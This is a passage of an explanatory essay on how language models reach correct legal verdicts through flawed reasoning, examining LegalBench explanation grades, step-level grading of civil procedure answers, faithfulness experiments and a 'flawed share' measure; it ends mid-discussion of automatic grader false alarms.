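# Right Legal Answers, Wrong Legal Reasoning: How Language Models Misapply Rules and Still Reach Correct Conclusions

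## What it means to reach a right verdict through a misapplied rule

A language model that answers a legal question usually produces a verdict, which is the final answer (such as "no jurisdiction" or "violation"), and a rationale, which is the written reasoning it gives for that answer. For a long time, most researchers marked only the verdicts, because that takes just an answer key, while marking rationales takes someone who knows the law. Those who do read the rationales keep finding correct verdicts supported by incorrect legal reasoning.

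Suppose Ana, a citizen of Oregon, sues Ben, a citizen of Nevada, in a US federal court for breach of contract and asks for $60,000. A federal court can hear a state-law claim like this one only under diversity jurisdiction, which requires that the parties be citizens of different states and that the amount in dispute be more than $75,000. Ana is asking for less than that, so the court has no jurisdiction. A model correctly answers "no jurisdiction" but explains that the law requires more than $100,000.

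The model reaches the right verdict in Ana's case using the wrong rule, and nothing in the case exposes the mistake. A claim of $20,000 or $500,000 wouldn't expose it either, because both thresholds give the same answer for those amounts. They give different answers only for claims above $75,000 and up to $100,000, so the model would look almost perfect on a test set with few such claims.

### Four combinations

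A verdict can be right or wrong, and its rationale can be sound or flawed, so there are four combinations. A right verdict with a sound rationale ("no jurisdiction, because $60,000 is not more than $75,000") is unsurprising, and so is a wrong verdict with a flawed one ("jurisdiction, because the threshold is $50,000"). The model above gave a right verdict with a flawed rationale.

The remaining case is a wrong verdict with a sound rationale, and whether it ever happens depends on the kind of question. In Ana's case it can hardly happen. Valid reasoning from the right rule and facts leads to "no jurisdiction", so a model that has both right and still writes "jurisdiction" has made an error of inference. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, take a similar view of multiple-choice questions on civil procedure. They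 treat a wrong conclusion from correct premises as a sign that the model left a premise out or never wrote it down.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it correctly predicted a court's decision. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three law students rated how comprehensively it worked through each step of the legal test. The ratings averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong (a correlation of 0.08). According to the paper, a model can mispredict a decision because the case is ambiguous or because it lacks context that the judges had. The sample was small (60 assessments of 22 cases), and most ratings were near the top of the scale,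 which would weaken any correlation. The ratings also measured comprehensiveness, which is not quite the same as freedom from error.

### What applying a rule consists of

American lawyers often describe legal analysis as four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 162 legal tasks, illustrates them with an imaginary company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and keeps a factory in Florida. Amy sues the company in federal court, and the court must decide which state is BusinessMart's "principal place of business".

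The issue is which state is the corporation's principal place of business. The rule comes from a Supreme Court case, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which located a corporation's principal place of business where its high-level officers direct and control its activities. The application is that the chief executive and the board are high-level officers and work in California, so the conclusion is California. The sales in Texas and the factory in Florida are irrelevant because the rule doesn't depend on them.

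A legal rule is roughly a list of conditions with an outcome attached. Applying it means showing how the facts meet or fail each condition that matters. This usually takes a small inference that appears in neither the rule nor the facts. For example, the lawyer has to infer that a chief executive counts as a "high-level officer", and an examiner most wants to see that inference.

### Ways for a rationale to go wrong

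In each row of the table below the verdict is right. The claim is Ana's, though one row changes the amount.

| Kind of flaw | Amount claimed | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated rule | $60,000 | The claim must exceed $100,000, and this one does not. No jurisdiction. |
| Invented or misread fact | $60,000 | Ana and Ben are both citizens of Oregon. No jurisdiction. |
| Skipped condition | $90,000 | Ana and Ben are citizens of different states. The court has jurisdiction. |
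| Invalid inference | $60,000 | The claim must exceed $75,000. Ana and Ben are citizens of different states, so there is no jurisdiction. |
| Conclusory explanation | $60,000 | Federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Ana, of Oregon, wants $60,000 from Ben, of Nevada. No jurisdiction. |

When a rule requires several conditions, one failure is enough for a "no", so a rationale can stop at the first failure without skipping anything it needed. A "yes" requires every condition, but a model that leaves one out can still be right if the facts happen to satisfy that condition.

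The conclusory explanation differs from the others because every sentence in it is true. It restates the rule, the facts and the outcome without connecting them. Guha and colleagues, who grade explanations separately for errors and for analysis, would pass it on errors and fail it on analysis. In their example, Alice sells Bob her bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules that covers sales of goods, governs the contract. They check whether the explanation connects the rule to the facts by saying that a bike is a good.

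The need to explain why the facts meet a rule's condition is easier to see when the condition is vague. One of the civil procedure questions that Mishra and colleagues use asks where Marla is domiciled, which depends on where she lives with the intention of staying indefinitely. She has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no settled plans after that. The expected answer is that open-ended plans count as an intention to stay indefinitely, so her domicile is in Colorado. A rationale that states the test and her plans, then concludes "Colorado", omits the only hard step, which is explaining why her plans meet the test.

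Researchers classify reasoning flaws differently, which affects how many they count. Mishra and colleagues use one broad category, misinterpretation, for misunderstood rules, partly applied rules and omitted context, and a separate category for invented facts. They also count an irrelevant premise as an error, even when it is true and valid. A more lenient grader would find fewer flaws in the same text.

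Marla's case shows that it can be hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is wrong. One model reached the right answer after describing her intent as "somewhat ambiguous". The grader, itself a language model (GPT-4o), marked this as a misinterpretation and classified the whole answer as a right conclusion from false premises. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they introduce the problem, so the model arguably made no mistake.

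None of these flaws is peculiar to old models. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark built on tasks from legal practice, lists missing reasoning steps among the errors of five of the six models it tabulates, and inaccurate application of the law for all six. (The lists record that an error type occurred, not how often.)

### The flawed share

To say how often right verdicts rest on bad reasoning, one needs a number that looks only at right verdicts. Let *A* be the share of all answers with a right verdict, and *C* the share with a right verdict and an error-free rationale. The flawed share is then

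$$\frac{A - C}{A}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and an expert sorts the answers like this:

| | Error-free rationale | Flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong verdict | 5 | 20 |

Here *A* is 0.75 and *C* is 0.60, so the share of right verdicts with flawed reasoning is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

The flawed share measures the errors that an answer key misses. It differs from the overall error rates, which were 25% for wrong verdicts and 35% for flawed rationales. Both of those rates include the 20 answers with a wrong verdict and a flawed rationale, which an answer key would have caught anyway. The flawed share excludes these answers, but it doesn't show how often a model reaches the wrong verdict. A model that is right one time in ten, always for good reasons, has a flawed share of zero.

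The difference *A* − *C* doesn't measure the share of right verdicts that rest on flawed reasoning. A much weaker model with *A* = 0.30 and *C* = 0.15 has the same 15-point gap, but it reaches half of its right verdicts through flawed reasoning.

The formula's result also depends on what counts toward *C*. If a grader counts conclusory explanations as error-free, *C* goes up and the flawed share goes down.

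Researchers can also skip the formula and sample right answers directly. In a study of civil procedure questions, *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), a law professor and a law student read the explanations for 16 correct predictions by a model built on Llama 2. Eight matched the expert analysis and eight did not. That would suggest that 50% of the model's right answers rest on flawed reasoning, but with only 16 answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to about 75%. An explanation could also differ from the expert's and still be legally sound.

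### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

So far the question has been whether the written reasoning is good law. A separate question, often confused with the first, is whether that reasoning produced the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how models explain themselves, uses the usual term for this second property, faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the output. An explanation can be fluent and persuasive but have little to do with that process.

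If the rationale of the model that wrote "$100,000" is faithful, the model used that threshold, and we can predict that it will get a $90,000 claim wrong. If the rationale is unfaithful, the verdict may have come from something else, perhaps a loose association between small sums and "no jurisdiction", and the stated threshold doesn't help us predict its other verdicts. A model can also state the correct threshold but reach its verdict through that loose association.

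A lawyer can judge whether reasoning is sound by reading it, but testing whether it is faithful takes an experiment. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed, swapped the legal authority that the model had to consider, and checked whether the verdict changed. For instance, they asked about the human rights convention's article on torture instead of its article on private life. Across seven open-weight models and four datasets, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Verdicts changed with the authority much less reliably, in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on the two datasets of court decisions where they swapped the legal question, and in 43.3% to 50.0% on contract clauses.

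An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate two articles or neither. So Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases where the right answers differ. There were twelve of these per model among the contract clauses, and verdicts changed in only 50.0% to 66.7% of them. These cases are better evidence, but a model that answers the same way twice when the right answers differ has gotten one wrong, so some of what looks like ignoring the authority is ordinary inaccuracy. The result does establish that naming the right authority is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, though it is hard to say how weak from samples this small.

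Even experimenters see only part of how a commercial model reaches its answer. Raina and colleagues paid for an average of roughly 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but OpenAI returned at most a short summary, which was often empty. They graded the final written assessment and made no claim about whether it faithfully reflected the model's reasoning.

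### Why this matters outside law

Developers also use language models to judge the output of other models. An AI labeler receives written principles and two outputs, picks the output that fits the principles better and gives its reasons. Its picks then serve as labels for training another model. These principles work much like legal rules. For example, "Do not reveal private information unless the person has already published it" has a condition and an exception, and a labeler can pick the right output while misunderstanding the exception. Developers who compare only the labeler's verdicts with people's may not notice the misunderstanding until they meet a batch of cases where it leads to the wrong pick, as in the example of Ana and the $90,000 claim.

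### Two legal rules for a right result with a wrong reason

US law treats a correct result reached through wrong reasoning in two ways. An appellate court reviewing a lower court's decision upholds a correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". But a court reviewing a government agency's decision can uphold it only on the reasons the agency gave.

The rule for agencies comes from the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganize the company. The Commission approved a plan that let other holders convert their preferred stock into stock of the new company but made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus interest. It relied on principles courts had set for people in positions of trust. The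 Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. Perhaps it did, but the Commission had not based the order on that experience, so the Court refused to uphold it.

Justice Frankfurter's opinion bases the difference on who has the power to supply the right reason. Sending a case back to a lower court would be wasteful if that court would only reinstate its decision on a ground the appellate court can formulate itself. But some grounds are policy judgments that Congress has entrusted to an agency alone, and a court cannot make them for the agency. Likewise, he writes, an appellate court cannot take the jury's place when a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found it. He adds that courts cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations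 behind it.

Agencies are something of an exception. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, observes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes, too, on grounds that Congress never stated. Friendly (1969), in *Chenery Revisited*, concluded that courts were applying three separate principles under the name *Chenery*.

The analogy with models is loose, because Chenery is about the division of power between institutions, and an agency that gives a wrong reason may still get its next decision right. But a researcher with an answer key and a worked solution is in a position rather like that of the appellate court, and can supply the right ground even if the model gave a wrong one. Someone who relies on a labeler for cases that nobody else has judged has no worked solution to supply that ground.

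The managers eventually lost the Chenery dispute. According to the 1947 decision on Justia, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on a new ground of its own. This time the Court upheld it.

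## LegalBench: grading the explanation as well as the outcome

LegalBench has an answer key for its verdicts, and for twelve of its tasks it also has guides to the reasoning that should lead to the verdict. Guha and colleagues used those twelve tasks in two ways. In the rule-conclusion version, a model gives only its verdict, and a program checks it against the key. In the rule-application version, the model also explains how the rule applies to the facts, and a person with legal training grades the explanation.

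LegalBench graded explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1. All three models are long obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the paper gives verdict and explanation scores for the same tasks, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how often the models reached right verdicts with flawed reasoning.

### The twelve tasks

Six of the tasks are about diversity jurisdiction, the rule in Ana's case. The simplest has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim. The hardest has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, so the model must track several states and amounts. The other six cover different areas of law.

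| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Abercrombie | How distinctive a product name is, in five categories from "generic" to "fanciful" |
| Hearsay | Whether evidence is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true |
| Personal jurisdiction | Whether a court in a particular state has power over a particular defendant |
| Successor liability | Which exceptions could make a company that buys another's assets answer for its liabilities |
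| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Whether a seller broke either of two federal provisions on deceptive sales calls |
| UCC or common law | Which body of law governs a contract |

The prompt states the rule, so the model doesn't have to remember it. The facts are also meant to be clear. Guha and colleagues left out cases on which "reasonable minds may differ", so a wrong answer is rarely a matter of opinion. They write that a human lawyer would almost certainly score 100% on the contract task.

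### Two grades for each explanation

The first grade, correctness, measures whether the explanation is free of errors. Guha and colleagues list five types: misstating the rule, misstating the facts, asserting the wrong legal outcome, making a logical error and making an arithmetic error. Because a wrong outcome counts as an error, an explanation can be graded correct only if its verdict is right. For example, Claude-1 called "Trim" a suggestive name for nail clippers, although the name directly describes what they do. This wrong verdict lowers the correctness score, but it could also be found by checking the outcome against an answer key.

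The second grade, analysis, depends on whether the explanation contains the inferences that lead from the facts to the verdict. An explanation with an error automatically fails on analysis, so a model's analysis score can't be higher than its correctness score.

LegalBench illustrates its two grades, correctness and analysis, with three explanations of which law governs Alice's sale of her bike to Bob. One applies the common law on the mistaken ground that it governs all goods, so it fails both grades. The other two correctly apply the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) and contain nothing false, so both pass on correctness, but only the one that includes the fact that a bike is a good passes on analysis.

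The answer guides set out the inferences that each question requires and the errors that models commonly make. One law-trained person used these guides to grade roughly 600 explanations per model. The guides should have made the grading more consistent, but with a single grader there is no way to know how often another lawyer would have disagreed.

### The 2023 scores

Each figure below is an average over the twelve tasks, in percent.

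| Model | Verdict alone | Explanation: correctness | Explanation: analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of explanations that were conclusory, meaning error-free but lacking analysis. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's error-free explanations were conclusory. On the contract task, all of its explanations were error-free, but only 47.8% contained analysis. On personal jurisdiction, 68.0% were error-free and 10.0% contained analysis.

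For GPT-4 and Claude-1, the difference is only about 2.5 points, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the hearsay task. On that task, GPT-4 scored 75.5 on correctness and 47.9 on analysis. In one question, the issue is whether Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car, and the evidence is Kelly's statement that a witness told her Henry was on his phone while driving. GPT-4 explained that the witness had spoken out of court and that the statement was meant to prove Henry was on his phone. The grader failed this explanation on analysis because GPT-4 hadn't explained how being on the phone bears on negligence.

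That standard is demanding, because many readers would think the connection too obvious to state. A more lenient grader could have passed answers like this one and closed most of the gap between GPT-4's correctness and analysis scores.

### A rough flawed share

The correctness score corresponds to *C* in the formula for the flawed share, because it requires both a right verdict and an error-free rationale. With the score for the verdict alone as a proxy for *A*, the flawed share is (89.9 − 82.2) / 89.9, or about 9%, for GPT-4, 25% for GPT-3.5 and about 23% for Claude-1. Counting conclusory explanations as flawed raises these shares to about 11%, 43% and 26%.

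These are derived from the published averages, and there are several reasons to distrust them.

The biggest problem is that *A* and *C* should describe the same answers, but here they don't. The verdict scores come from a prompt that asked only for a verdict, and the explanation scores come from one that also asked for reasons. A model may reach a different verdict when it has to explain itself. If it gets more verdicts wrong, *C* falls, and the drop looks like flawed reasoning behind right verdicts. If it gets more right, the formula can give a negative share, which is impossible. This happens in five of the 36 pairs of scores. For instance, GPT-4 scored 91.4 on personal jurisdiction for its verdicts and 94.0 for the correctness of its explanations.

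Other experiments in the same paper used five tasks outside these twelve. On four of them, GPT-3.5 scored higher, by up to 21 points, when the prompt described the task in plain language instead of technical language. The gap between GPT-3.5's verdict and correctness scores is 19.5 points, so a change of prompt could in principle produce a gap of that size.

The verdict and correctness scores also use different metrics. A correctness score is the percentage of explanations that pass. Most verdict scores are balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each possible answer. If the right answer is "no" for 25 of 30 claims, a model that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 83% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Successor liability verdicts are scored with F1, which gives partial credit to a model that finds some of the exceptions. On that task, GPT-4 scored 57.1 for its verdicts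 and 19.1 for correctness. Without it, GPT-4's rough flawed share falls from about 9% to about 5%.

Finally, the grader read only 30 explanations per model from each of the six diversity tasks, which have about 300 questions each. If 21 of those 30 are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. These tasks make up half of each average.

Even so, some gaps between verdict scores and explanation correctness in the diversity tasks are hard to dismiss. Each cell below gives the verdict score, then the correctness of the explanations.

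| Diversity task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 100.0 / 96.7 | 88.4 / 86.7 | 83.4 / 86.7 |
| 2 | 99.8 / 100.0 | 87.3 / 53.3 | 92.9 / 73.3 |
| 3 | 97.0 / 96.7 | 89.4 / 83.3 | 84.3 / 53.3 |
| 4 | 100.0 / 93.3 | 90.1 / 70.0 | 97.9 / 43.3 |
| 5 | 93.2 / 76.6 | 92.6 / 66.7 | 81.0 / 36.7 |
| 6 (most complex) | 90.5 / 80.0 | 77.3 / 6.7 | 56.4 / 53.3 |

On the most complex task, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3 for its verdicts, but only two of its 30 explanations were correct. If all 28 incorrect explanations had come with wrong verdicts, the model would have done much worse on these yes-or-no questions than guessing normally would. Some of them very probably came with right verdicts, though we can't tell from the scores how many.

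GPT-3.5's verdict scores on the first five tasks range only from 87 to 93, while the correctness of its explanations ranges from 53 to 87. Someone who saw only the verdict scores would think the five tasks were about equally hard for the model.

### Sophia v. Ava

On one of the simplest diversity questions, GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict with a flawed explanation. Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for legal malpractice and asks for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that there is no jurisdiction because the claim is too small. But it also wrote that the parties are not diverse "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states". Being from different states is what makes parties diverse, so the fact GPT-3.5 cited satisfies the condition it said was unmet.

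The mistake did not change the verdict because the amount alone was enough for a "no". If Sophia had asked for $100,000, the same mistake would have led to the wrong verdict.

GPT-3.5's verdict arguably did not rest on the mistake. It concluded that there is no jurisdiction because the claim doesn't meet the required amount, which is a sound reason on its own. But in Ana's case, the wrong $100,000 threshold was the only reason the model gave. Guha and colleagues would mark both explanations incorrect, since a single error is enough. A flawed share based on their grades therefore counts all right verdicts whose explanations contain an error, though only some of those verdicts depend on the error.

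Claude-1 made a similarly harmless mistake about personal jurisdiction. A lawyer who lives in Texas buys a bike from David, who runs a bike shop in Louisiana. The seat explodes just after she rides back across the border, and she sues David in Louisiana. Claude-1 answered that the Louisiana court has jurisdiction over him and gave as its first reason that he is domiciled there. The facts don't include where he lives. Claude-1 made that up, or perhaps inferred it from the shop's location, and the grader marked the explanation incorrect.

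Claude-1's second reason was that David does business in Louisiana and that the claim arises from a sale he made there. The paper criticizes only the statement about domicile. The second reason would normally be enough for jurisdiction, so the verdict is probably right even without the invented fact.

Models also cited the wrong part of a rule. The Telemarketing Sales Rule has one provision on what sellers must disclose and another on what they must not misrepresent. Some explanations described a failure to disclose but cited the provision on misrepresentation. The task's only question is whether the seller broke the rule, so a "yes" would still match the answer key.

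### Why rules with several conditions forgive errors

A small calculation shows how many errors can go undetected when a rule has two required conditions, as diversity jurisdiction does. The error rate is invented for illustration and does not come from LegalBench.

Suppose a model writes down a judgment on each of the two conditions and finds jurisdiction only if it thinks both are met. Suppose also that it misjudges each condition 10% of the time, independently of the other. Its rationale is then free of errors with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, whatever the facts are. The other 19% contain at least one error, and how often such an error changes the verdict depends on the facts of the case.

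In a case like Sophia's, exactly one condition is unmet. The model wrongly finds jurisdiction only if it misjudges that condition and judges the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. It therefore reaches the right verdict with probability 0.91. It judges both conditions correctly with probability 0.81, so the probability that it reaches the right verdict despite at least one error is 0.10. This means about 11% of its correct verdicts (0.10 / 0.91) involve an error.

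If both conditions are unmet, the model gets the verdict wrong only if it misjudges both, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. It is right with probability 0.99, and the flawed share is (0.99 − 0.81) / 0.99, or about 18%. If both conditions are met, any error turns a "yes" into a "no", so the model is right only when it makes no errors and the flawed share is zero.

| Conditions unmet | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with no errors | Flawed share |
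|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| One | 91% | 81% | 11% |
| Both | 99% | 81% | 18% |

The model reasons equally well in all three rows, but its accuracy ranges from 81% to 99%. The flawed share is highest where accuracy is highest. On a test set full of claims that fail on both conditions, the model would score very high, and grading against the answer key would miss nearly all of its reasoning errors.

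Most of these hidden errors are like GPT-3.5's. When one condition is unmet, the 0.10 is made up of 0.09 where the model correctly identifies the unmet condition but wrongly rejects the other, and 0.01 where it gets both wrong. The verdict rests entirely on a mistake only in that 0.01, or about 1% of right verdicts.

The effect grows with the number of conditions. For a rule with *k* unmet conditions (at least one), *m* met conditions and an error rate of *e* for each, the flawed share is

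$$1-\frac{(1-e)^{k+m}}{1-e^{k}(1-e)^{m}}$$

With five conditions, one of them unmet, and the same 10% error rate, the model reaches the right verdict about 93% of the time, but 37% of those verdicts come with at least one error in the rationale.

Real models won't follow this exactly. A confusing set of facts could cause a model to get several conditions wrong at once, so the errors may not be independent. A model that stops at the first condition it marks as unmet also makes fewer statements, so it has fewer chances to be wrong.

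Other rules have several alternative grounds, any one of which is enough for a "yes". Under these rules, "yes" is the verdict that can be correct despite an error about one of the grounds. Personal jurisdiction partly works this way, because a court can have power over a defendant who lives in the state or over one whose business there gave rise to the claim. That is why Claude-1 was probably still right even though it invented David's domicile.

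The zero in the table also depends on the model checking each condition. A model that assumes a condition is met will be right whenever it is. The hearsay results suggest that the models were doing this. Guha and colleagues split the hearsay questions by type of fact pattern and compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on each type. Each model was right on 97% of the 29 standard cases, in which someone offers an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. On 20 cases in which the statement served some other purpose, and so was not hearsay, GPT-4 was right 45% of the time and GPT-3.5 25%.

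So both models probably called many out-of-court statements hearsay without properly checking their purpose. If they did, some of their correct verdicts on the standard cases were lucky. A grader might not notice this from an explanation of a standard case, because the explanation can truthfully say that the statement is offered to prove its truth. The evidence comes from the cases where the statement is offered for another purpose, and the groups of cases are small enough that the paper warns against using them for rigorous statistics.

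### LegalBench since 2023

LegalBench is still in use, mostly as a test of verdicts and other short answers. On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's public LegalBench leaderboard had Claude Fable 5 in first place with 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 had 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon had 88.30%. The top twenty models were within about three and a half points of one another, and Vals AI calls the benchmark "largely saturated".

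That 88.56% isn't comparable to GPT-4's 89.9% in 2023, because GPT-4's figure covers only the twelve tasks above, while the leaderboard also covers the benchmark's other types of reasoning, including tasks that models find harder. The leaderboard's figure for drawing conclusions is a closer comparison, and the best models score about 92% on it. Vals AI may score those tasks slightly differently, but GPT-4's score already left little room for improvement.

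The explanations have very likely improved, but the leaderboard can't show by how much because it reports only accuracy. It lists rule-application among LegalBench's categories but gives no grades for explanations. Part of the reason is the work that grading requires. According to Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts LegalBench's task pages, the public evaluation code covers only tasks without open-ended answers. Rule-application is graded by hand using a gradebook, so someone has to read every explanation from every new model.

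A later study, *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), also compares verdicts. It tested three recent models on 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks against a system made by Aethis, where all three authors work. The system uses a language model to turn legal rules into code, then applies the code to the facts with a logic solver. The authors report that it was significantly more accurate than each of the models, and that it led Anthropic's models by up to 41 points on tasks where a rule has several parts. These results need some caution because the company was testing its own product, and the authors attribute much of the system's lead over GPT-5.4 to the format of the prompt.

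Simpson and colleagues' own test cases are more relevant here, because they wrote many of them so that misapplying an exception would change the verdict. The rules have the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right verdict in 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. They then ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and the model failed all 70 runs. Such consistency suggests that it misapplied a rule rather than making random mistakes. It may also have misapplied the rule in some of the 61 cases it got right, where the exception made no difference to the verdict, but a count of right verdicts can't show that. By April most of the seven failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same.

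It isn't clear whether anyone has graded newer models' explanations with LegalBench's guides. The original grades would also be useful. With those grades and the models' answers, one could count the right verdicts among the explained answers themselves and use that as *A*, which would remove the main problem with the rough flawed shares above. In the GitHub discussion *Evaluation data of rule_qa for GPT4, GPT3.5, and Claude*, users asked whether the team planned to release these grades. The first reply linked to the answer key for a different task, and the last message follows up on the request. The grades may have been released since then.

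## Civil procedure questions: checking each step of the reasoning

LegalBench's scores for verdicts and explanations come from different prompts, so they give only a rough estimate of how often a correct verdict comes with flawed reasoning. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both the verdict and the reasoning in each answer. They divided each rationale into steps and checked every step. One of their error categories is a right conclusion drawn from false premises.

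The published scores imply that about 40% of right answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, came with at least one error in the reasoning. The true figure is probably much lower, perhaps half that, because the grader, also GPT-4o, flagged many steps that people considered sound.

### Textbook questions with the law supplied

The 175 multiple-choice questions come from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a study guide for American law students. Each question opens with a passage that explains the relevant law, including precedents and exceptions, so a model has to apply the rules but not recall them. The book also explains why one option is right and the others are wrong.

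Many of the questions contain traps. In one, the model must pick the smallest amount in controversy that lets a federal court hear a diversity case, and the options include both $75,000 and $75,000.01. The statute requires more than $75,000, so the correct answer is $75,000.01. Mistral-7B, a small language model, chose $75,000.

The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI and Llama-3-8B from Meta. All five models are now old. Mishra and colleagues prompted each model to reason in numbered steps and then choose an option. They call the steps before the final choice premises, and each model averaged between 3.7 and 5.6 premises per question.

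### Errors in premises and errors in conclusions

A premise can contain a misinterpretation, an invented fact or irrelevant material. In the rationales that people graded, 115 of the 131 error labels marked misinterpretations. Invented facts were rare, perhaps because the prompt supplied both the law and the facts.

The conclusion gets its own label, which depends on whether the chosen option is right and on what is wrong with the premises.

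| Conclusion label | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong, from false premises | A company sues a former employee for libel under state law, and he counterclaims under a federal statute. The model finds federal jurisdiction because of the counterclaim, which doesn't count. |
| Wrong, from incomplete premises | The answer depends on a state statute and on the Constitution. The model analyzes only the statute, then picks an option that is wrong about the Constitution. |
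| Right, from false premises | The model picks the right option, but at least one premise contains an error. |
| Right, from incomplete premises | The premises are true but don't fully justify the right option. |
| Right, with hallucinated content | The model picks the right letter but changes the text of the option. |

A dispute over a drug contract shows how a right conclusion can follow from false premises. Castor, a California company, sues Pollux, also from California, in state court for refusing to make a drug as agreed. Pollux argues that federal patent law forbids him to make it and moves the case to federal court. He isn't entitled to do so, because a defendant can move only a case that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court. Castor's claim is for breach of contract, which is a matter of state law, and a federal defense doesn't change that.

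The model correctly answered that the case doesn't belong in federal court. But in one of its premises, it said this was because Castor had filed in state court. Every case that a defendant moves to federal court starts in state court, so this reasoning would rule out all such moves. The same reasoning would have led to the wrong answer if Castor had sued under a federal statute.

The human annotator marked a second error in the same rationale, where the model described the parties as "two California companies" although Pollux is a person. This makes no difference because both parties are Californian. The annotator's own note makes a similarly harmless mistake by calling Castor's contract claim a tort. Under the study's scoring, either of the model's errors would be enough to fail the rationale.

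### Soundness, accuracy and correctness

Mishra and colleagues report three scores. Soundness is the share of a rationale's premises that contain no error, averaged over all rationales. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model chose the right option. Correctness, as this study defines it, is the share of questions on which the model chose the right option and no premise contained an error.

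In the formula for the flawed share, accuracy is *A* and correctness is *C*. The last column below shows the flawed share calculated from the published scores. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 37.1 | 13.1 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 | 45.1 | 13.7 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.7 | 41.7 | 21.7 | 48 |
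| GPT-4-turbo | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 73.7 | 44.5 | 40 |

GPT-4o chose the right option on about 129 of the 175 questions. The grader found no error in its rationales for about 78 of those questions and at least one error in each of the other 51.

GPT-4o's soundness is much higher than its correctness because a single bad premise makes the whole rationale count as incorrect. GPT-4o wrote 5.6 premises per question, and if its errors had fallen on them at random, only about 26% of its rationales would have been error-free. At least 44.5% were, so the errors were concentrated in some of the questions. Mishra and colleagues suggest that most premises repeat the passage and that the errors mostly occur in the few that draw a new inference, which is the application step of IRAC.

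For GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, the most common error in the conclusion was reaching the right one from false premises. This is mostly a result of their higher accuracy, not a weakness peculiar to strong models. GPT-4o chose a wrong option on 26.3% of the questions and the right option with some error on 29.2%. Llama-3-8B did the latter about as often (31.4%), but wrong conclusions were its most common error because it chose a wrong option on 54.9% of the questions.

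The accuracy scores may not be very stable. In the same paper's comparison of prompts, GPT-4o scored 82.6%, apparently on nearly all the same questions, and the paper doesn't explain the nine-point difference.

### How often the grader flags sound reasoning

People needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade one rationale, so Mishra and colleagues built an automatic grader for all 875. It runs GPT-4o on each rationale several times. One run checks for errors of any kind, and others check for misinterpretations and irrelevant premises. To find invented facts, GPT-4o writes questions about each premise and answers them from the passage. A further run combines the findings and discards those that seem mistaken. The grader can also compare the rationale with the book's explanation.

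This grader can't detect when a rationale reaches a correct conclusion from incomplete premises. It marks such rationales as sound, so it can pass conclusory explanations and understate the share of flawed rationales. The effect is probably small, because human graders found only one such conclusion among the 120 rationales they graded.

False alarms probably have a larger effect. The grader passed 86% to 94% of the premises that people considered free of errors, depending on the model that wrote them, but a rationale passes only if all of its premises do. If the grader passes each sound premise 90% of the time, independently of the others, a faultless rationale with four premises passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and one with five passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The grader would then flag about four in ten faultless rationales, about the same share as it flagged among GPT-4o's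 right answers.

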